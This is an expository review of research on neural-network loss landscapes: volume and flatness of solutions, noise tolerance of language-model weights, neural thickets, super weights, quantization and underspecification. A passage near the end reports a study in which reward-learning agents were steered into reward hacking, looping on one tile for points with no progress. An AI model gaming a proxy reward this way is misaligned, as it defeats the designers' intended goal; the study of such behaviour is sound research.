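Experiments with poisoned data gave the hypothesis its first support. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, once normally and once with a term that rewarded wrong answers on additional photographs. Both networks fitted all the training data, but the normal one classified 97.1% of test images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%. The estimated volume of the region around the normal network was larger by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size of their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a region only 9% wider in every direction has that much more volume. These results show that some solutions fit the training data but do badly on test data, and that those found by poisoning occupy small regions, but not how much space all such solutions occupy together.

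Random guessing directly tests the total size of the acceptable region. Researchers draw random weights until a network fits every training example, so each network that fits is a fair sample of the solutions. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* found that such networks generalized about as well as those trained with SGD.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. They used 16 handwritten digits, all zeros and sevens, and produced 2,000 networks that fitted them by random guessing and another 2,000 by SGD. With the original starting weights, test accuracy was 82.8% for random guessing and 83.6% for SGD. The large initial weights produced confident outputs, so the gradient almost vanished as soon as the network fitted the data. With standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%, while random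 guessing stayed about the same. The best solutions therefore occupied only a small share of the total volume. Increasing width improved SGD but not random guessing, and increasing depth made both worse.

Random guessing is feasible only for tiny data sets, because a random labelling fits N two-class examples with probability 2⁻ᴺ. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead used a simulation method from physics to estimate the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test performance. On larger data sets, the most common low-loss networks generally performed at least as well as networks trained with SGD, though this advantage was weaker in wide networks.

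Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of data explains the conflict. They studied networks with weights of ±1 using the Wang–Landau algorithm. This is a random walk through weight space that becomes less likely to enter a combination of training and test accuracy the more often it has been there. The corrections needed to make all combinations equally frequent give their relative volumes. For a network with about 76,000 weights, the test accuracy of the most common kind of perfectly fitting solution compared with gradient descent as follows:

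| Training images | MNIST, most common | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, most common | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On both data sets, the gap in accuracy between gradient descent and the most common solutions narrowed as the number of images grew. On MNIST, this is partly because both were approaching 100%. With 30 images, the most common solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, which consists of pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent's remaining advantage fits the results for the ±1 perceptron, where algorithms find rare solutions that generalize better than typical ones.

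### Small solutions that generalize better

Fan and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, all correctly labelled, and then measured every network's local volume using the training loss on the smallest fraction. A network trained on all 60,000 images also fits any 60 of them, but its volume was much smaller than that of a network trained on those 60 alone. Its test accuracy was nevertheless higher, at about 98% compared with about 67% for the network trained on 60 images.

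This supports the claim that training finds large solutions, since training on 60 images never produced the small, much better one, but it contradicts the claim that larger solutions always generalize better. The poisoned networks and those trained on more data both satisfy constraints beyond the original training set, which may explain their small volumes. How well they generalize depends on whether the extra constraints are correct. Fan and colleagues also found that wrong labels shrink the volume more than the same number of correct labels, and infer that most small solutions are bad even though the best ones are also small.

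With more data, the large solutions that generalize badly no longer fit the training set, and training finds solutions that were comparatively small when there was less data. In one type of MNIST network, the longest radius that Fan and colleagues measured was proportional to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training images. A thousandfold increase in data therefore cut this radius to about 28% of its length.

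Among networks trained on the same data, those with larger volumes still tended to do better. Smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the highest loss in a neighbourhood of the weights, both increased volume and test accuracy. But on two tasks, separating points on a spiral and arithmetic modulo 97, training sometimes found solutions with less volume than those found with larger data sets. Fan and colleagues point out that many small solutions may together occupy more space than a few large ones, which cannot be detected by measuring local volumes.

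The arithmetic task also produced grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and learns to handle new examples only much later. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed, while the local volume shrank steadily and the test accuracy rose sharply. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that solutions that generalize occupy more volume in grokking tasks. This is compatible with the shrinking local volume, because that study estimated the total volume of all such solutions, while Fan and colleagues measured the volume around one network at a time.

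### Flatness in many dimensions

Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove that the benefit of flatness weakens sharply as the number of inputs grows. They consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and solutions whose sharpness is at most 2/η, so that gradient descent with learning rate η can settle there. The gap between training and test error for such solutions goes to zero as the number of training examples N increases, so flatness does help. In the worst case, though, it shrinks no faster than

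N^(−2/(d+1))

up to a constant, where d is the number of inputs. Halving this bound takes 8 times as much data with 5 inputs and about 10¹⁵ times as much with 99. The theorem concerns sharpness rather than volume, and real tasks may be easier than the worst case.

The problem comes from neurons that are active on very few training examples. Such a neuron can have large weights and still add little to the sharpness, because the loss averages over all the examples. With many input variables, neurons that respond to only a few examples are easy to find, and a flat network can use them to fit noise one small group of examples at a time. Weight decay prevents this by penalizing large weights however rarely a neuron is active, and Liang and colleagues note that solutions with small weights avoid the exponential dependence on d. In one of their simulations, gradient descent with a large learning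 rate ended with a mean squared error of about 1.1 without weight decay and about 0.06 with it.

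## How far a language model's weights can be moved

For language models with billions of weights, adding random noise to the weights and rerunning the usual benchmarks is a simpler test than estimating a volume. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* with chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. They measured general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and refusal of harmful requests (AdvBench).

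### A flat floor under random noise

To choose a direction δ, Chen and colleagues draw an independent standard normal number for every weight. They then measure the score at θ + αδ for increasing α, so α is the typical change in a single weight. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. The programming score held for a while and then collapsed:

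| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Such a curve, plotted upside down so that lower is better, looks like a basin with a flat floor and steep walls. In both Llama and Qwen, the floor was narrower for programming than for general knowledge. The floor for refusals was as wide as the one for general knowledge in those two models, but much narrower in Mistral.

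The floor also widened with model size. The smallest of six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion weights, had no floor, and its scores declined gradually from the start. The floor of the 32-billion model was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion one. Since the length of the noise vector is α√d, where d is the number of weights, the larger model's weights could be moved about four times as far without leaving the floor. But the noise is not scaled to the size of each weight, so the rescaling objection applies to this comparison too.

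Each plot shows only one random direction. To test whether these were typical, Chen and colleagues sampled many more and counted how often the score stayed exactly the same. If 51 out of 51 random directions leave the score unchanged, one can be 99% confident that more than 90% of all directions would. The number of weights doesn't matter, because the calculation is the same as estimating a coin's bias from 51 flips. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report 99% confidence that over 90% of directions leave the refusal score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with their other results for the same model, in which the refusal score was constant only up to 0.001 and the programming score was zero by 0.006. The test is therefore stronger evidence that most directions are alike than it is that the floor extends to 0.01.

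### Why scores have a floor when the loss does not

The floor appears only when each answer counts as right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues used a benchmark based on the probabilities the model assigns to text, the curve was smooth.

A simple threshold can produce this difference. Suppose the correct next token's logit (its raw score) is 3 higher than the runner-up's, and noise in the weights changes this lead by a random amount with standard deviation s. If the model always picks the top token, it picks the wrong one with a probability of about one in a billion at s = 0.5, 0.13% at s = 1 and 6.7% at s = 2. Any noise changes the logits, but the choice of token hardly changes until s is around 1. Long answers make the collapse steeper, since an error rate of 0.13% per token gives a 33% chance of at least one error over 300 tokens.

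Chen and colleagues argue that thresholds are only part of the explanation. When they added noise to Qwen2.5-7B and had it always pick the top token, its refusals of a harmful request changed in wording but remained refusals. So some token changes are harmless, although refusals are a favourable case because they can be worded in many ways.

### Random directions and the worst direction

For small noise, the average rise in the loss around a minimum is

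½α² tr(H)

where tr(H) is again the sum of all the curvatures. A version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights, which Chen and colleagues trained for comparison, follows this rule at first. Its loss rose by 0.02 at α = 0.005 and by 0.08 at α = 0.01, four times as much for twice the noise. (Beyond that it rose faster.) The formula gives a total curvature of about 1,600, or an average of only 0.000013 per direction.

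The average curvature is a poor guide to the curvature in the steepest direction. The noise vector at α = 0.01 has a length of about 113 and raises the loss by 0.08. If the steepest direction in this network had a curvature of 10, a move of 0.13 along it would raise the loss by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues used gradients to look for the displacement of a given length that does the most damage to the large models. For every model and benchmark, the score had already reached its worst value at the smallest step they plotted, so the plots don't show how short a ruinous step can be. The acceptable region extends far in nearly all directions but only a very short distance in a few.

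### A guarantee that covers every direction

A theorem from research on classifiers that must withstand altered inputs connects the two cases. Let S(θ) be a benchmark score between 0 and 1, and let p(θ) be its average when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every weight. For any displacement Δ,

p(θ₀ + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ₀)) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

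The bound comes from comparing two clouds of noisy weight settings, one around θ₀ and one around θ₀ + Δ. Suppose 90% of the first cloud succeeds. The second cloud succeeds least often if these successes lie where the first cloud is densest relative to the second. The ratio of the two densities depends only on the position along Δ, so in this worst case a flat boundary perpendicular to Δ separates success from failure. If the boundary is a distance t from θ₀, then p(θ₀) = Φ(t/σ). After a move of length ‖Δ‖ towards the boundary, the remaining distance is t − ‖Δ‖ and the score is Φ((t − ‖Δ‖)/σ). Replacing t with σΦ⁻¹(p(θ₀)) gives the bound.

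For refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and a noisy score of 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 at a displacement of 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. They list 0.01 as the guaranteed region, but the guaranteed score at that distance is only 0.02.

Random noise of the same σ on about 7.6 billion weights has a length of about 260, nearly 70,000 times the guaranteed distance. A sharper proof could not close this gap without more information about the model, because the bound is exact in the case of the wall. A random vector of length 260 has a component of only about 0.003 in any one direction, so it crosses a wall 0.0038 away only 10% of the time, and a model that close to a wall can still score 0.9 under the noise.

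The guaranteed distance is also small compared with ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set). Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a standard set of instructions moved its weights by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate, and the official long-context version of the model is 152 away. To guarantee a score of 0.5 at a distance of 3.14, the model would have to score 0.9 with σ at about 2.5, but its programming score is already zero when σ is 0.006. Because the basin is not a ball, distance alone can't establish that a model lies inside it. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these fine-tuned models do, because 152 is less than the length of the noise.

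### Training a network to tolerate noise

A network can be trained directly to tolerate noise in its weights. Chen and colleagues add fresh noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights at each step, compute the gradient at the noisy weights, and apply it to the original weights. A GPT-2 trained this way for 300,000 steps reached a loss of 2.97 on web text, compared with 2.94 for ordinary AdamW. After both networks were fine-tuned on instructions, the noise-trained one had the lower loss, at 3.37 compared with 3.49. It learned the new task almost as fast as the other network.

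They infer that random noise sets an upper limit on the damage from well-intentioned fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve a model. Their measurements do not support this for displacements of equal length. In a series of shorter runs, noise of 0.005 per weight raised the AdamW network's loss from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text, raised it to 3.51, although the typical weight had moved only 0.00005, a hundredth as far.

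A weaker claim is that networks that tolerate more noise also forget less. The shorter runs compared several training methods, including sharpness-aware minimization and a form of dropout that multiplies the network's internal signals by random numbers. The table gives the loss on the original text. The last column is for fine-tuning on C4 with a typical change of 0.00035 per weight:

| Training method | Before | With noise of 0.035 | After fine-tuning |
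|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 |
| Noise added to weights | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 |
| Sharpness-aware, strong setting | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 |
| Dropout, weak setting | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 |

The network trained with noise did best in both tests. But the network trained with weak dropout forgot more than the AdamW network, even though it tolerated noise much better. Noise tolerance is a useful indicator of forgetting here, but it doesn't predict forgetting as strictly as Chen and colleagues describe.

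### Neural thickets

The flat floor suggests that a random change to the weights either does nothing or does harm. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, report that in large models it often helps. They measure the solution density, the share of random perturbations that do at least as well on a task as the original model:

P(S(θ + ε) ≥ S(θ))

where ε is Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in their main measurements. They tested 500 perturbations of each Qwen2.5 model. Between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, the density rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation with a given result.

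Gan and Isola also found that perturbations that improved performance on one task tended to worsen it on others, so the perturbed models were specialists more than generalists. To measure this specialization, they ranked the perturbations by performance on each of seven tasks and subtracted the average correlation between the rankings from 1. The result is 0 if the rankings are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated. Gan and Isola describe the region around a large model's weights as a thicket of such experts.

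Their method for using them, RandOpt, needs no gradients. It draws up to 5,000 perturbations, scores each on 200 examples of the task, keeps the best 50 and lets them vote on each new question. They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning methods, giving each the same amount of computation for training. The accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in per cent, were:

| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
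|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 89.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 60.6 | 63.1 | 63.5 | 73.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 28.7 | 28.0 | 27.9 | 35.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| USPTO (classifying reactions) | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 43.0 |

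RandOpt has an advantage in this comparison because it uses 50 models to answer each question instead of one. Gan and Isola note that a single selected perturbation does substantially worse, and that voting also helps models trained with PPO and GRPO. In one Countdown comparison, voting raised both to about 79%.

Some of the improvement is also just better formatting. Gan and Isola examined the answers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, where RandOpt reached 86.7%. They found that 19.0% of the questions had become correct only because the answer was now in the required format, and 12.3% because the model now solved the problem. Formatting therefore accounts for about three fifths of the gain in this analysis, which used a strict answer checker. The original model scored about 56% under that checker but 79.8% in their main results on the same benchmark, so formatting probably matters less in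 the main results.

### Do the gains come from the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, and added these to the logits at every step, so each copy was slightly biased toward different tokens. They then selected the best copies and combined their answers by voting, as in RandOpt. On MATH-500, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while perturbing the weights with the same number of copies gave 74.7%. In a larger comparison at equal budgets, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better on three.

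For strong models, even selection adds little. Dufour and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the unmodified OLMo model at a moderate level of randomness and took a vote, which scored 92.1% on Countdown, compared with 91.7% for weight perturbations. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting alone, which was one reason they thought the perturbed weights contributed something more. Selection mattered more in weaker models, where many of the random copies were poor.

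The high accuracy of RandOpt is therefore weak evidence for experts in weight space, because a vote among varied answers can be about as accurate. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out such experts, but any that exist may be hard to pick out. In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, Lžičař compared a search restricted to a few directions with the full search on four sets of Countdown problems. The restricted search did better on two sets and worse on the other two.

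Both groups used noise of about the same size, so the solution density should be consistent with the flat floor. If noise leaves a model's ability unchanged but flips a few borderline answers in each direction, about half of the perturbed models will match or beat the original by chance, which makes a density of 60% less surprising. The rise from near 0% to just over 60% may therefore largely reflect the appearance of the floor, since almost any noise harms a small model without one.

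Real differences between tasks are also compatible with a flat overall loss, as Gan and Isola point out. Suppose two tasks have the losses

½x² + 0.1x and ½x² − 0.1x

Their average, ½x², has its minimum at x = 0. Moving to x = 0.05 raises the average by only 0.00125, but it raises the first loss by 0.00625 and lowers the second by 0.00375. Pretraining averages over many tasks, so it can settle where the average loss is flat but the losses on individual tasks still slope in different directions. A random move then helps some tasks and harms others. Most of these effects are too small to see in a plot of one random direction, but choosing the best 50 of 5,000 perturbations selects the largest improvements.

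### Single weights that break a model

A model that tolerates small changes to all its weights may not tolerate a large change to one of them. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting a single weight to zero can destroy a model's ability to produce text. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, rose by three orders of magnitude, and accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Llama-7B has one such weight, according to Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than that one, did little harm.

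Super weights are usually in an early layer, where they produce an extremely large internal signal. The residual stream carries this signal through the rest of the network, and the signal keeps the probability of very common words such as "the" low. Without the super weight, these words become more likely and meaningful words less likely. The signal appears whatever the input is, so Yu and colleagues can locate the weight by running the model once and looking for the signal.

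In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in all five models for which they used the published positions. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000, and zeroing one in Mistral-7B made its perplexity infinite. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can thus lose the ability to write while still ranking four given answers fairly well.

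Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models and saw no effect. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but the result shows only that size is a poor way to find them, since these models may have super weights that are not among their largest.

Zeroing a model's super weights ruins it, even though this moves the weights only a short distance. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.83, so zeroing any two weights moves the model by at most 1.2. Random noise of 0.001 per weight would move it by about 36 but change each super weight by only about 0.001. Tests with random noise therefore almost never reveal this fragility.

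Larger components can be critical too. *Mixture-of-experts* models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of experts sharply lowers output quality, especially in mathematical reasoning.

### Rounding errors and shared errors

Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, routinely tests how much error a model can tolerate. If the allowed values are a distance q apart, rounding changes a weight by up to q/2, and typically by q/√12. Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.08 and 0.08. With 8 bits there are 256 allowed values, and the typical error is about 0.0002, well within the flat floor of Qwen2.5-7B. With 4 bits there are only 16, and the typical error is 0.003. Random noise of that size lowered the model's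 programming score from 0.88 to 0.80. Practical methods can do better than this comparison suggests, because they can round in ways that do less harm.

One large weight can make the rounding too coarse for the other weights in its block. If the block also contains a weight of 0.83, and the 16 values have to cover the range from −0.83 to 0.83, they are 0.11 apart, and all the ordinary weights round to the same one or two values. Yu and colleagues avoid this by storing the super weight separately at high precision and clipping the other large weights. Simple rounding then works with much larger blocks. They also keep the very large internal signals at high precision when rounding the rest, which makes simple rounding competitive with more elaborate methods.

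Errors shared by many weights do more damage than independent errors of the same size. When a neuron adds up 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, independent errors of 0.001 in its weights mostly cancel and change the sum by about 0.064. If every weight is too high by 0.001, the sum rises by about 4.1.

*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a similar effect in three language models. The study replaced the weights in each layer with a small set of shared values, then randomly changed these values while preserving their order. Doing this in two blocks of layers raised perplexity more than 100,000-fold. When the study also corrected each layer's overall scale and offset, the collapse came much later and was less severe. Larger models were more robust, possibly because their wider layers can tolerate more error.

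The same distinction matters for analogue chips, which can store weights as electrical conductances. Random variation between the memory cells resembles the independent noise in these experiments. But in some types of memory, the conductances also decay together over time. This changes the scale of a whole layer, so a model that tolerates independent noise may not tolerate this decay.

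## Networks that match on tests and differ elsewhere

Weights in an acceptable region are guaranteed only to meet the threshold that defines it. Two networks with the same average loss on a test set can make different mistakes on it, behave differently on other inputs, and use different internal computations to reach the same answers.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a model of an epidemic that has only two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average duration D of an infection. At first the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference, and the training loss stays flat when β and D change together without altering it. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D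 = 2. Both settings fit the early data equally well, but the first forecasts a peak with 30% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of 4.5%.

### Hessian Null Space Continuation

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, search for such differences in neural networks. Their method, HNC for short, starts from a trained network θ₀, the anchor, and changes its weights while keeping its outputs nearly the same. It measures the change in the outputs f with the function-matching loss

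L(θ) = ½ E‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

where the average runs over a fixed collection of inputs, the probe set. Keeping this loss below a ceiling defines a behavioural acceptable region around the anchor.

The anchor is always a minimum of this loss, so no curvature there is negative. HNC treats a direction as flat if its curvature is below a chosen fraction of the largest one, between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³. It then repeats four steps:

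1. Find flat directions at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a short distance along them.
3. Restore the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent on the function-matching loss.
4. If the loss is still above the ceiling, undo the move, shorten the next one and recompute the flat directions. Otherwise keep the new weights, and recompute the flat directions from time to time.

In the two-weight network with anchor (1, 1) and 1 as the only probe input, the flat direction is (1, −1). A move of length 0.1 along it leads to (1.071, 0.929), where the output is 0.995. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 then brings the output to 1.00003, but the hidden signal, which equals a, has risen from 1 to 1.07. The flat direction has also turned slightly, so HNC must recompute it to keep following the curve.

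HNC can also steer towards networks with a chosen property. If φ measures that property, the weights move along

(I + H/μ)⁻¹∇φ

where μ is the flatness threshold. This formula divides the part of ∇φ along a direction of curvature h by 1 + h/μ. Flat directions keep nearly all of it, and a direction 100 times steeper than the threshold keeps about 1%. The Hessian of a vision transformer with 22 million weights would fill 1.9 petabytes, so HNC never writes it out. It computes only products of the Hessian with single vectors, each of which costs about as much as one gradient.

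Changing the weights in a direction where the task loss has no curvature can still raise that loss, because training usually stops where the loss has a slope. Huang and colleagues moved the weights of a small network along the flat direction in which its task loss rose fastest. The loss grew about tenfold, and the slope contributed 100 to 1,000 times as much to the rise as the curvature did. When they held the outputs fixed instead, the task loss stayed within 10% of its starting value.

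### Memories without fixed points

A recurrent network feeds its hidden activity at one time step back into the next. HNC moves the weights, but while the network runs, the weights stay constant and the activity moves through a separate space with one axis per hidden unit. A fixed point in that space is a pattern of activity that reproduces itself when there is no input.

Huang and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units and 4,611 weights to remember three bits, each set by the latest pulse on one of three input channels. The trained networks stored the eight possible memories as eight stable fixed points of activity, arranged like the corners of a cube. The researchers then used HNC to move the weights along random flat directions, and the fixed points disappeared. Activity stayed within eight separate regions but kept moving inside them, mostly in directions that don't affect the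 output. The network still solved the task with over 99.9% accuracy.

Harder tests revealed differences between the anchor and the networks that HNC found. One network, steered towards a different arrangement of its activity, recovered less well when the experimenters disturbed that activity. Another, steered towards different dynamics, gradually lost its memories during long delays. The unsteered network made more errors when the pulses were stronger than in training.

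Ordinary training did not undo the steered changes. Huang and colleagues resumed SGD from the steered networks for 8,000 steps, and the weights settled nearby instead of returning to the anchor. The unsteered walks changed the representations about as much as starting from a new random seed does, and only steering produced larger differences.

### A vision transformer with different representations

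The larger experiment used a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues held its outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places and steered its internal representations away from the anchor's. They compared representations with CKA, a score that is 1 if two networks arrange the same images in the same way, ignoring rotation and overall scale. Steering lowered the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the anchor.

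The weights moved by only 1.3% of their norm, and top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1%. Yet by CKA, the new network was less similar to the anchor than seven other trained vision models and an untrained transformer were. Random noise that lowered accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so damage does not explain the low similarity. The comparison with the untrained network depends on the similarity score. Steering by the number of nearest neighbours each image has in common across the two networks produced a network that was less similar to the anchor than every trained model was, but more similar than an untrained one.

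The outputs also matched fairly well beyond the probe set. On ImageNet and three altered versions of it, the new network and the anchor largely classified the same images correctly. Their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.8, at least as high as the agreement between the anchor and copies whose last training stage used a different random seed.

This freedom affects what researchers can infer from a network's internal activity. Brain-Score, for example, rates networks by how well their activity predicts brain recordings. Huang and colleagues steered a single network and moved its score for one area of monkey visual cortex between 0.618 and 0.719. That range of 0.101 is wider than the 0.074 they found across seven architectures. The range was 0.039 on images and recording sites not used for steering.

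### Equal reward, different behaviour

In reinforcement learning, very different behaviours can earn the same reward. In the boat-race task, an agent moves around a ring of eight tiles, four of which carry arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. A clockwise lap earns a net 4 points in eight moves. Stepping on and off a single arrow tile earns a net 1 point in two moves, which is the same rate. The designers want laps, so the points are a proxy for the true return, which measures clockwise progress.

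Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on the true return, and all ten learned to circle the track. They then used HNC to change each agent's actions as much as possible while preserving an estimate of the proxy reward. Three of the ten agents ended up reward hacking by stepping on and off one tile, making no net progress. Because HNC changed the agents' behavior deliberately, this does not show that further training would have led to reward hacking. But agents trained on the proxy alone learn the same exploit without HNC, so it is not hard to find.

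Different behaviour can also be better. In another task, where simulated flies follow an odour plume to its source, HNC found a policy that tracked the edge of the plume and earned about the same reward as the anchor. When the odour was sparse or the wind noisy, the anchor failed every time, but the new policy sometimes succeeded.

### How many directions are flat

Huang and colleagues trained 75 convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-100 to see how this freedom depends on model size and task difficulty. The networks had about 76,000 to 2.7 million weights, and the subsets had 7 to 100 classes. The share of flat directions grew with network width and shrank with the number of classes.

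Part of this trend follows from counting constraints and weights. Fixing 100 outputs on each of 512 images imposes 51,200 constraints. The smallest network for that task has 81,748 weights, so at least 37% of its directions are flat to second order, whatever it has learned. For the largest network, the minimum is 98%. With 7 classes, at least 95% of directions are flat even in the smallest network. The measured curvature also shows that the directions HNC followed were less flat on harder tasks and flatter in wider networks, which counting alone cannot reveal.

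The share also depends on the threshold. In the recurrent network, it rose from 37% to 99% as the threshold rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻² of the largest curvature, and the spectrum had no gap that would provide a natural cut-off.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a finite probe set does not guarantee agreement on other inputs, and they found that larger probe sets preserved the function better. HNC also explores only the connected region around one network, so it gives no information about separate regions.

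### Underspecification

Practically important differences also arise without steering. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They look for underspecification by training the same network repeatedly with different random seeds and applying stress tests, which probe behaviour the ordinary test doesn't cover. If the only problem were a mismatch between the training data and the real world, all the networks should fail in the same way.

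They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a shared pretrained starting point. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, followed by the standard deviation across copies:

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
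| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet (unusual settings) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50s varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted images. Two ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Some of that increase is unsurprising, because networks that are usually wrong have many ways to disagree.

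The same pattern appeared in applied systems. Ten classifiers of eye disease differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and their performance varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Language models fine-tuned to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models.

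Networks with similar pretraining losses can generalize differently after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of cities. The models differed only in their random seed, and their final losses were within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On examples that mixed the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Choosing models by pretraining loss hardly helped. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best.

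To test whether internal representations caused the difference, Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good one. Copying its internal activity raised their accuracy on mixed examples to 27% and 28%. Copying its outputs brought the models' predictions closer together but left that accuracy at about 7%. Two models can therefore agree closely on current inputs and still respond very differently to the same further training.

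Safety can also vary between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Random sampling of the answers accounts for part of that gap.

### Prediction churn

Retraining a model can change individual predictions even if overall accuracy stays the same. This is known as prediction churn. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that churn without any gain in accuracy can disrupt systems built around the earlier model. It also raises a question of fairness, since an applicant's outcome may depend on which of several equally accurate models an institution happens to use.

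Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured churn on nine chemistry benchmarks by training each network on a random resample of the same data. Between two retrainings, accuracy changed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but 8.0% to 21.8% of the predicted classes flipped.

Accuracy doesn't reveal most of the predictions that change between retrainings, because newly correct predictions offset newly wrong ones. On BACE, a two-class benchmark with 242 test molecules, about 39 predictions changed, while accuracy moved by only 1.8 points, or about four molecules. With two classes, each changed prediction goes from right to wrong or the reverse, so roughly 22 must have changed in one direction and 17 in the other.

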